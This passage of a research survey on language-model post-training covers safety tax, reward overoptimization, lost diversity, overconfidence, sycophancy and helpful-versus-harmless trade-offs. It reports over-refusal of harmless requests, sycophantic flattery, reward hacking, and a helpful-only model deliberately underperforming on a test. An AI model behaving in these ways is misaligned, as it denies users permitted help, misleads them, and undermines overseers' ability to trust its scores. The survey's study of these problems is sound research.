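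They justify this with a result about KL divergence, the measure used in the KL penalty. Let p be the model's current probabilities, α the total probability of responses that the classifier accepts, and r any set of probabilities that includes only accepted responses. Then

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

where p⁺ is p with the rejected responses removed and the rest rescaled to total 1. The last term is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the safe target closest to the model is its own filtered output.

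For example, suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability 0.6 and two safe ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Filtering out the harmful response raises the safe ones to 0.75 and 0.25, a divergence of 0.92 from the original model. Another model might also give only the safe responses, but with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Training the original model to imitate it would produce a divergence of 1.87, and the extra 0.95 would not make the model any safer. The added instruction also changes the probabilities somewhat, so the method only approximates the ideal. Lee and colleagues accept that divergence alone doesn't determine how well a model performs afterwards.

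The next table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B. The harmful-response rate is the average over three sets of prompts. False refusals are refusals of harmless requests from a test called XSTest.

| Training | Reasoning | Harmful responses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 46.6% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 64.0% | 26.7% | 61.6% |
| SafeChain | 60.9% | 49.6% | 1.6% |
| STAR-1 | 65.0% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
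| THINKSAFE | 64.4% | 22.5% | 2.0% |

THINKSAFE lowered the score by half a point here and by one point on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Differences this small could easily be noise. For instance, the drop on AIME for the 1.7-billion-parameter model is one correct answer out of 240.

DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores by less than a point in this experiment, compared with 39 points in the one by Xie and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and different training. Lee and colleagues used low-rank training for every method, at a fifth of the learning rate (the size of each update). Gentler training seems to protect a model's reasoning even when the safety data are crude. It also made DirectRefusal much less effective, leaving more than a quarter of responses harmful.

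### Taking the conflict out of each update

Developers can also reduce the tax with reinforcement learning, by rewarding safety and reasoning at the same time. Sun and colleagues reward a model for recognising harmful intent as it reasons, keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice when it refuses. They call these rewards verifiable, but another language model assigns them, following guidelines written for each prompt. Maths and coding problems in the same training run have ordinary automatic checks.

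At each step, the method works out which change to the parameters would most improve safety, s, and which would most improve reasoning, r. If the two point in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part of s:

s′ = s − [min(0, s·r) / ‖r‖²] r

With two parameters, r might be (1, 0) and s might be (−1, 2). Their dot product s·r is −1, so the safety change would undo some of the reasoning change. The formula gives s′ = (0, 2), which still improves safety and doesn't affect reasoning.

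Sun and colleagues describe their method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax" and report no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee is narrower than this claim, because it holds only for very small steps and the kinds of reasoning problems in the training data. The method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety updates, to avoid weakening those updates too much. This could give the least protection to the abilities that safety training is most likely to damage.

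Training on reasoning problems also makes the final score hard to interpret. Suppose training on those problems alone would raise a model's accuracy by 5 points, but combining it with safety training raises accuracy by only 1. By the definition at the start of this section, there is no tax, because the model improved. Yet its accuracy is 4 points lower than it would have been without the safety training, which a developer choosing how to train a model would want to know.

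### Safety as a goal or the way it is taught

Most of the measured loss of ability seems to come from how developers train for safety. The model s1.1-7B lost 39 points when trained on refusals in one wording and 9 when trained on the same refusals in another. SafeChain made two models worse at reasoning without making them safer, which is hard to explain if models lose ability because they become safer. InstructGPT lost a third of its translation score to RLHF even though its labellers had put helpfulness first, so a model can lose a lot of ability with hardly any safety training.

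InstructGPT also suggests that unfamiliar data are not the whole explanation. Its reinforcement learning used the model's own responses, yet it reduced performance on DROP, SQuAD and translation more than imitating the labellers' responses did. A better, broader explanation is that training changes parameters that many abilities share, and nothing protects the abilities that the training data leave out. Unfamiliar text, high learning rates and long training runs all make these changes larger. Including pretraining text and reasoning problems helps because they train some of the abilities that would otherwise be left out. The survey reports that merging models, which can be as simple as averaging their parameters, worked best among several remedies for the loss of ability caused by RLHF, though a slight loss remained.

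False refusals are more closely tied to the goal of safety, and reasoning tests don't measure them. Xie and colleagues found that training on just 10 examples from STAR-1 raised a model's safe responses from 38.3% to 98.2%, so the model clearly already had the ability to refuse. But it then answered only 30.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 100%. Learning when to refuse is harder than learning to refuse, and some mistakes are likely when a harmless request closely resembles a dangerous one.

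## What goes wrong when fine-tuning is pushed too far?

Rewards only approximate what developers want, so training a model harder on a reward can eventually make it worse. Developers can train harder by running more steps, raising the learning rate or weakening the KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. They can also search harder for high-reward responses without changing the model, using best-of-n sampling. The model writes n responses, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Raising n from 4 to 1,000 makes the search much more aggressive.

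All of these raise the reward, but they can also lower the true quality of the responses or make a model overconfident, less varied or too ready to agree with its user.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of the labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

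They measured how far the model had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. With reinforcement learning, the gold model's score (the "true" reward in this experiment) followed

true reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly overoptimization counteracts it. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.3 as example values.

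| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −4.3 |

The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at about d = 10.3 here, and returns to zero where log d = α/β, at about d = 28. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady progress up to d = 28, although the model would by then be no better than when training began.

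A slightly better reward model can allow much more fine-tuning before the true reward starts to fall. If β were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would move from d = 10 to d = 20, and the best true reward would rise from 3.1 to 5.0. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as they made the reward model larger. Training the reward model on more comparisons generally helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered much less, since the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter versions peaked at almost the same distance.

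Best-of-n sampling followed a different curve, d(α − βd). The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher even when they are far too long. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the learned reward would then be a gain in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the reward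 but would never fall.

The gold model made the experiment possible, but the curves don't include the errors human labellers can make when they prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so Gao and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to more capable models.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for response length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

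Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimization using real human comparisons. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one to train the assistant. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the other did. The gap suggests the assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to the reward model it was trained with. Errors that both reward models shared would not show up in this test, so the problem could have started earlier.

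Bai and colleagues also saw overoptimization in the assistant's replies. Early versions often recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed even slight displeasure. To collect data on harmlessness, the researchers had asked people to pick the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply looked like. Evasive replies were easy to learn and scored highly. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed this.

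### Less varied responses

Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses over equally acceptable ones that score slightly lower. Korbak and colleagues showed that the optimal model without a KL penalty gives only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. Some loss of variety is therefore part of the training's purpose.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the stages of training for two base models on summarising and following instructions. They measured diversity in wording, topic and logical content, both across several responses to the same prompt and across responses to different prompts. RLHF reduced diversity substantially compared with supervised fine-tuning, but models trained with it also performed better on unfamiliar prompts. A developer might well accept this trade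 for reliable summaries, but perhaps not for story ideas.

Losing diversity also matters less if the lost responses were bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes counting differences in meaning only among responses that reach a minimum quality. Suppose a base model writes 100 different programs, 5 of which work, and a tuned model writes 40 different programs, 30 of which work. The tuned model's output is less varied overall, but it contains six times as many different working programs.

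Some tasks, though, require unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions at each of two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models chose 7 far too often, as people do, and Meta's Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, but their answers were spread much more evenly. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models most often repeated none, whereas the base models usually repeated about as many as a random sequence would.

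West and Potts then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, and also a version of hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models. Tulu is a set of models that Ai2 trained in stages from Llama 3.1.

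| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Instruction tuning caused much of the drop in performance at hide-and-seek, DPO added to it, and the final reinforcement learning changed little. An assistant could avoid the problem in these games by using a random number generator, but it can't so easily use a program to choose an original idea.

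In a much smaller test of creativity, people compared four-line poems on four topics, with five poems per topic from each of three models. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on every topic, but never the most pleasant one. Judges' overall preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality. If the same is true of labellers generally, a reward model trained on their preferences will tend to favour pleasant, familiar writing. Four topics are too few to show how large this effect is.

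### Overconfidence

Post-training can also leave a model poorly calibrated. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched less closely.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 13 open models from five families. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the finished models' median probability for their chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Post-training changed accuracy on this test by only a few points, but it increased the chosen answer's lead over the runner-up by a factor of between two and twenty across all the models and tests.

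Reinforcement learning could cause overconfidence even when the reward is always correct. Suppose a model can tell only that answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If it chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is calibrated, but its average reward is only 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always chooses A, its average reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time, so the model's probabilities no longer show how likely its answers are to be true.

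### Less human-like choices

Post-training also makes models worse at predicting what people will do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They gave models written transcripts of the experiments and measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses.

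The base models were better at predicting people in almost every direct comparison. The average gap, in standard deviations, was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training to process images. These gaps are small, but they have grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models' predictions improved.

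The loss of variety explains only part of this. If tuning had only made the models more decisive, their top choices would have matched participants' responses as often as before, but they matched less often. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes the mistakes people make and the shortcuts they take. This would help a model tutor maths but make it worse at simulating a maths student.

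Fine-tuning can also make models more human-like, so fine-tuning itself isn't to blame. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on responses from earlier psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did in experiments it hadn't trained on. The improvement was 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the usual loss. Describing the participant in the prompt made almost no difference for base or tuned models.

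### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for example by praising a bad plan or dropping a correct answer because the user disagrees. It is probably the clearest case of a model doing too well on the wrong reward, because people often give higher ratings to responses that agree with them.

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

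The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial couldn't easily have revealed the problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the responses. Bai and colleagues' split-data test can also miss an error that both reward models share.

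Two studies from October 2026 followed models through training and found that rewards based on approval don't simply create sycophancy from nothing.

### What comes from pretraining and what comes later

Yao and colleagues tested two kinds of sycophancy separately. In the first test, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. In the second, they let the model answer and then objected.

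They also separated how much a claim influences a model from how large a lead the model's answer has to begin with. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. The natural logarithm of their ratio, which measures the right answer's lead, is 0.69. A claim that shifts this value by 1 towards the wrong answer makes the wrong answer more likely. If post-training changes the probabilities to 0.97 and 0.01, the lead grows to 4.6, and the same shift no longer changes the answer. The tuned model looks less sycophantic even though the claim influences it just as much.

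Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and some sources had more influence than others. A professor's claim, for example, had more influence than one from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each of five finished models on four sets of questions. In 196 of the 200 cases, the claim that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on the finished model. Post-training often made the differences larger. Part of the effect was not due to trust, because mentioning an option without endorsing it also made the model more likely to choose it.

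When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the post-trained models dropped theirs more often at every level of certainty. If the user named a wrong alternative instead, the post-trained models switched to it between 61% and 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim came before the question. Some switched almost as often when they had been nearly certain of their original answer. A model that gives up certain and uncertain answers equally often isn't treating the objection as evidence.

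Preference training didn't consistently make models give in more. In the Tulu models, giving in was most common after instruction tuning, and DPO reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, an earlier generation of Ai2's family, it increased at every training stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct, one of the finished models, mostly resisted when it was certain. The tested models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering could behave differently.

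In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They wrote the model's first answer themselves. In one example, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the prewritten answer is that this was wrong. The user then disagrees, asks whether the assistant is sure, or makes a neutral remark. The neutral remark serves as a control, because models sometimes change their answer without any pressure.

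In most of these training histories, models gave in to pressure before post-training began. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first stage of pretraining, disagreement from the user made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon the planted verdict. Within 2,000 steps of midtraining, which included instruction data, the effect had grown to 59 points. In a small K2 Horizon model, the effect was present from the first checkpoint. In Apertus, another open model, it stayed low until instruction tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. From base model to finished model, the effect typically changed by 11 points, rising in some models and falling in others.

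This partly conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly stand by their answers. The tests differ, and a model may be less likely to stand by a planted moral verdict than a factual answer it chose itself. The models differ too, because recent base models such as OLMo 3 have already been trained on assistant-like text. The rise during OLMo 3's midtraining fits this explanation well, but other changes in the data could also have caused it.

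Huang and Cai also found that post-training largely determines which questions a model gives in on. They tried to predict which questions these would be for finished models, after accounting for answers that changed without pressure. When the user stated an opposing opinion, predicting from the same model's checkpoint after DPO removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error. Predicting from a model trained differently from the same base removed at most 44%, and predicting from the base model removed at most 15%. Two assistants built on the same base can therefore be equally sycophantic on average but give in on different questions.

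### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for overoptimization is to stop training sooner, which gives up any further improvement. A KL penalty may do little more than stopping early does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty, though they caution that results might differ under other training settings. Bai and colleagues used such a small penalty that they thought it might be unnecessary. To know when to stop, developers also need a measure of quality other than the reward, which usually means paying people to compare responses during training.

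More preference data lets developers train further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ measures how much responses vary in quality, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 30,000 comparisons support a K of about 6.4 and a gain of at most 3.6σ. A hundred times as many support a K of 11 and a gain of at most 4.7σ.

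Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, broadly fit this pattern. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moves a model further from its starting point for the same gain, so developers can't simply copy these values of K into a training run.

Developers can also make the reward model harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses better. Prompts unlike the reward model's training data could make training unstable or cause it to collapse, so the developers kept to familiar prompts. They left maths and competitive programming to automatic checks, after including maths prompts in RLHF had lowered a maths test score by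 2%. This makes training more stable but limits what the model can learn from people's preferences. Another option is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. This takes more computing and doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

A more direct approach is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and assistants about once a week, using people's judgments of the latest versions. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and the distances from each round add up. Splitting the training into k rounds would then add βd log k to the true reward. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4.

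Each round needs new human labels, and the comparisons get harder as the responses improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model matched people's choices in 74% of comparisons between responses from their early models, but in only 67% of comparisons between responses from the latest ones. RLHF also makes responses more alike, so Bai and colleagues collected data from several versions of the assistant at once. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that repeated rounds and other remedies have not completely eliminated reward hacking or the loss of diversity.

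Developers can reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that adds a bonus for novelty. On a general test of conversation, the method produced more varied responses than ordinary RLHF, and GPT-4 rated them higher. However, the bonus is another imperfect reward that a model could learn to exploit.

To limit sycophancy, developers can reduce a model's reward when it gives in to the user. If they judge success only by how rarely the model changes its answer, training may make it less likely to change any answer, so that it rejects good corrections along with bad ones. Yao and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal levels of certainty. In their view, a model should keep a firm answer when the user merely objects, give more weight to credible sources than to discredited ones, and change its answer more easily when its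 certainty is low. None of their models did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least some of them.

Huang and Cai's results also mean that developers need to test the model after each new post-training run, because they can't rely on tests of a related model to find the questions on which their own will give in. For a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, testing its previous checkpoint identified the most vulnerable questions with 90% precision, compared with 50% for testing a model trained differently from the same base.

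## Does training a model to be helpful also make it safe?

A model that follows instructions well will usually give a polite answer when a user asks for one, so training for helpfulness also makes its behaviour safer in such cases. But most users don't mention safety, and some ask for something harmful. The claim that training a model to do its tasks well also makes it harmless depends on how the model responds to these users.

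### Respectful when told to be

Ouyang and colleagues compared the toxicity of InstructGPT and GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, some of which invite offensive continuations. An automatic detector scored the models' continuations, and labellers also rated the continuations of 1,729 openings. The researchers varied the instruction given with each opening.

| Instruction | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
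|---|---|
| Be respectful | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | About the same |
| Be toxic | Much more toxic |

InstructGPT was more respectful than its base model when told to be respectful, and more offensive when told to be offensive. Without either instruction, training made little difference. Better instruction following explains all three results.

This is unsurprising, because the labellers put helpfulness first in training. OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when they judged the finished models, "since this is what we really care about". The team had postponed the question of when a model should refuse, partly because harm depends on how people use the text. A toxic sentence in a chatbot's reply could hurt the reader, but the same sentence could help a developer train a program to detect abuse. The team also stopped asking labellers to mark outputs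 as potentially harmful, because this required too much guessing about how customers would use the outputs.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, without being told to be truthful. The labellers had rewarded truthfulness in training. Helpfulness training can therefore improve a model's default behaviour in the ways that people reward, but it doesn't automatically improve it in other ways.

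A low toxicity score can also be misleading. The version of GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but labellers liked its continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or broken. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful also made it more biased on one test, which used pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotype. An unbiased model would assign both sentences the same probability, but the instruction pushed InstructGPT's probabilities further apart.

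Ouyang and colleagues thought the greatest limitation of their models might be that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They warned that making a model better at following people's intentions also makes it easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation.

### Preferences that point in opposite directions

Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and collected feedback on each separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, which training then treated as the worse one. The first two rounds produced about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

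The researchers trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Those trained on only one kind did "significantly worse than chance" on the other. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so these models scored the wrong response higher more than half the time.

For example, suppose a reward model learns from helpfulness data to prefer whichever response does more of what the user asked. Suppose also that in 80% of harmlessness comparisons, one response helps with something harmful and the other doesn't, while in the remaining 20% both comply equally. The reward model prefers the harmful response in every comparison of the first kind and is right half the time by chance in the second, so its overall accuracy is only 10%.

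Reward models trained on both kinds of data could do well on both, and larger ones found this easier. Bai and colleagues showed this by changing how heavily the harmlessness data counted in the loss:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ, the weight on the harmlessness loss, from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first classify a request as harmful or harmless and then score the responses on that basis. If so, a larger model would make fewer mistakes in the first step.

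The trained assistants showed the same pattern. Those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to lead into harmful behaviour than those trained on both kinds of feedback, which were still very helpful. This is strong evidence against the claim that training for helpfulness also makes a model safe, because the assistants had the same training method and starting model and differed mainly in the feedback.

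Different goals don't always conflict like this. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the training data, large reward models learned to judge summaries without getting worse at judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from how the researchers collected the data, which had made early versions of the assistant evasive. They wanted the assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. To collect such replies, they recommended having people choose the best response instead of the more harmful one. This could reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the assistant would still refuse to help with harmful requests.

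### Five measures of trustworthiness

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured how this kind of training affects other qualities people want from an assistant. They trained four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, then either PPO or DPO.

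| Quality | What the test measured | Effect of the whole training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative opening | Little change |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | From under 40% to over 80% |
| Ethics | Failure to recognise that an act is wrong | From 57% to 38% (PPO) or 40% (DPO) |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | About 25% lower |
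| Privacy | Leaks of private information in conversation | About 12% higher |

The last two changes are relative to the starting level. Only ethics clearly improved, and Li and colleagues had expected it to be closest to what was rewarded in the data.

Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes and most of the loss of accuracy appeared during supervised fine-tuning. In these experiments, toxicity also rose slightly in that stage, when the model imitated preferred responses, then fell again when it was trained to favour them over rejected ones. The responses themselves may explain why. The detector rated 5.7% of the preferred responses as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so imitation exposed the model to some toxic text, while the comparisons favoured responses that were less toxic on average.

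Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy caused the increase in agreement with stereotypes, because the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users. The same tendency could also partly explain the good ethics result. A model did badly on the stereotype test if it answered yes when asked whether it agreed with a stereotype. On the ethics test, all 983 acts were wrong, so a model did well by answering yes when asked whether an act was against human morality. A model that simply said yes more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. A fairer ethics test would include acts that aren't wrong.

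Li and colleagues' truthfulness result also conflicts with earlier ones. InstructGPT improved on TruthfulQA, as did Bai and colleagues' larger models, whose improvement grew with model size. Li and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models, but these earlier findings are evidence against that for truthfulness.

### The same conflict inside reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used newer tests to repeat the comparison of reward models and also examined the networks' internals. They trained 54 reward models from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on Bai and colleagues' data, a third on helpfulness, a third on harmlessness and a third on both.

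The harmless-only models had learned little more than to prefer refusals. On XSTest, which includes dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them, they ranked the responses correctly 98.67% of the time when refusing was right, but only 5.76% of the time when answering was right. An assistant trained on their scores would learn to refuse almost everything.

The next table shows how often the reward model picks the better of two responses on three helpfulness tests. In the adversarial test, the worse response is written to look more helpful.

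| Test | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, hard version | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| MT-Bench, easy version | 36.3% | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial version | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

Tanwar and Atanasova take the last row as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. The first row suggests another explanation. The model is right only 16% of the time on ordinary pairs, so it mostly prefers the less helpful response, and that preference would also make it right whenever the more helpful-looking response is the wrong one.

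This matters for their main measure, "retention". Of the cases that at least one of the two specialised models judged correctly, retention is the share that the mixed model also judged correctly. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests, which they interpret as a sign that the two goals interfere. But if two models have nearly opposite preferences, one or the other will be right in almost every case, so retention will be close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. On the adversarial test, retention was 24% and accuracy 21%, and the mixed models were barely less accurate than the helpful-only ones.

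The evidence of interference is much stronger on dangerous requests. In one test, Do Not Answer, the harmless-only models were right 89% of the time, but the mixed models retained only 33% of those correct judgments. On another set of dangerous requests, the figures were 96% and 43%. Adding helpfulness data evidently made these small models much less cautious.

Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons, or units of the network, that were most active for each goal. Nearly half of these neurons served both goals, and the helpful and harmless models used them in incompatible ways. Although they made up less than 5% of the network, they had a large effect on its scores. Bigger networks may keep the goals more separate, which would fit Bai and colleagues' results, but this study didn't include any.

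### Models that developers build to be helpful only

Developers now deliberately build models without harmlessness training to test them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic needs this version because testers can't tell whether the finished model could do a task it refuses, such as running a disinformation campaign.

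The helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell well short of the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and the finished model refused such tasks. A more capable successor could lose the protection that comes from limited ability while keeping the protection that comes from safety training.

The test works only if the helpful-only version performs as well as it can. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic on one way it checked this. The company took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version, and had another Claude model look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and half-hearted help.

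Anthropic has also released one model in two forms, described in its *Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. Both forms share the training that made the model useful, so this training can't be why Fable 5 blocks these tasks. Mythos is not a helpful-only model, though. Anthropic reports that its successor, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

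The most detailed comparison is *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It covers helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, along with some open models. Some of the original safety training had clearly survived. The Sonnet 4.5 version still refused many harmful requests, and the Opus 4.5 version refused some. After giving a harmful response, the Sonnet 4.5 version often called it inappropriate when the user asked about it.

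Most of the helpful-only models also ignored a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) that told them to refuse harmful requests, although they obeyed other system prompts. InstructGPT became more respectful when told to be, because it had learned to follow instructions. But a model that has learned to comply with every user can fail to follow instructions to behave safely.

Some of the problems had nothing to do with dangerous requests. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 supported users who described delusions. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked an unrelated question, ordinary assistants almost always offered sympathy before answering, but many helpful-only models answered without acknowledging the loss. Most people would find the sympathetic reply more helpful, so training a model to comply with everything can make it less helpful in a broader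 sense.

Test scores from the helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 were also a less reliable measure of its ability. Researchers gave the model a goal, then information suggesting that a high score on an arithmetic test would interfere with it. The helpful-only version deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5, and in its written reasoning, it put the goal ahead of accuracy.

These models are weaker evidence against the safety claim than they may seem, because the study defines a helpful-only model as one trained to comply with all requests, however harmful. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data came closer to training a model on ordinary tasks and leaving harmful requests out, so their comparison is a better test of whether making a model useful also makes it safe.

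Another experiment in the same study partly supports the safety claim. The researchers instruction-tuned base models only on harmless maths conversations, which had nothing to do with refusing. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, and some of them often refused harmful requests.

The refusals probably came from pretraining. Recent pretraining data includes conversations in which assistants refuse requests, so training a base model to answer like an assistant could also bring out refusals. GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, was trained before such conversations were common, which may be why helpfulness training didn't make InstructGPT similarly cautious. If so, training for usefulness can make a model safer, but only because its pretraining data includes responses from models that other developers trained for safety. The effect also varied between base models, so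 a developer couldn't rely on it.

### Refusing too much

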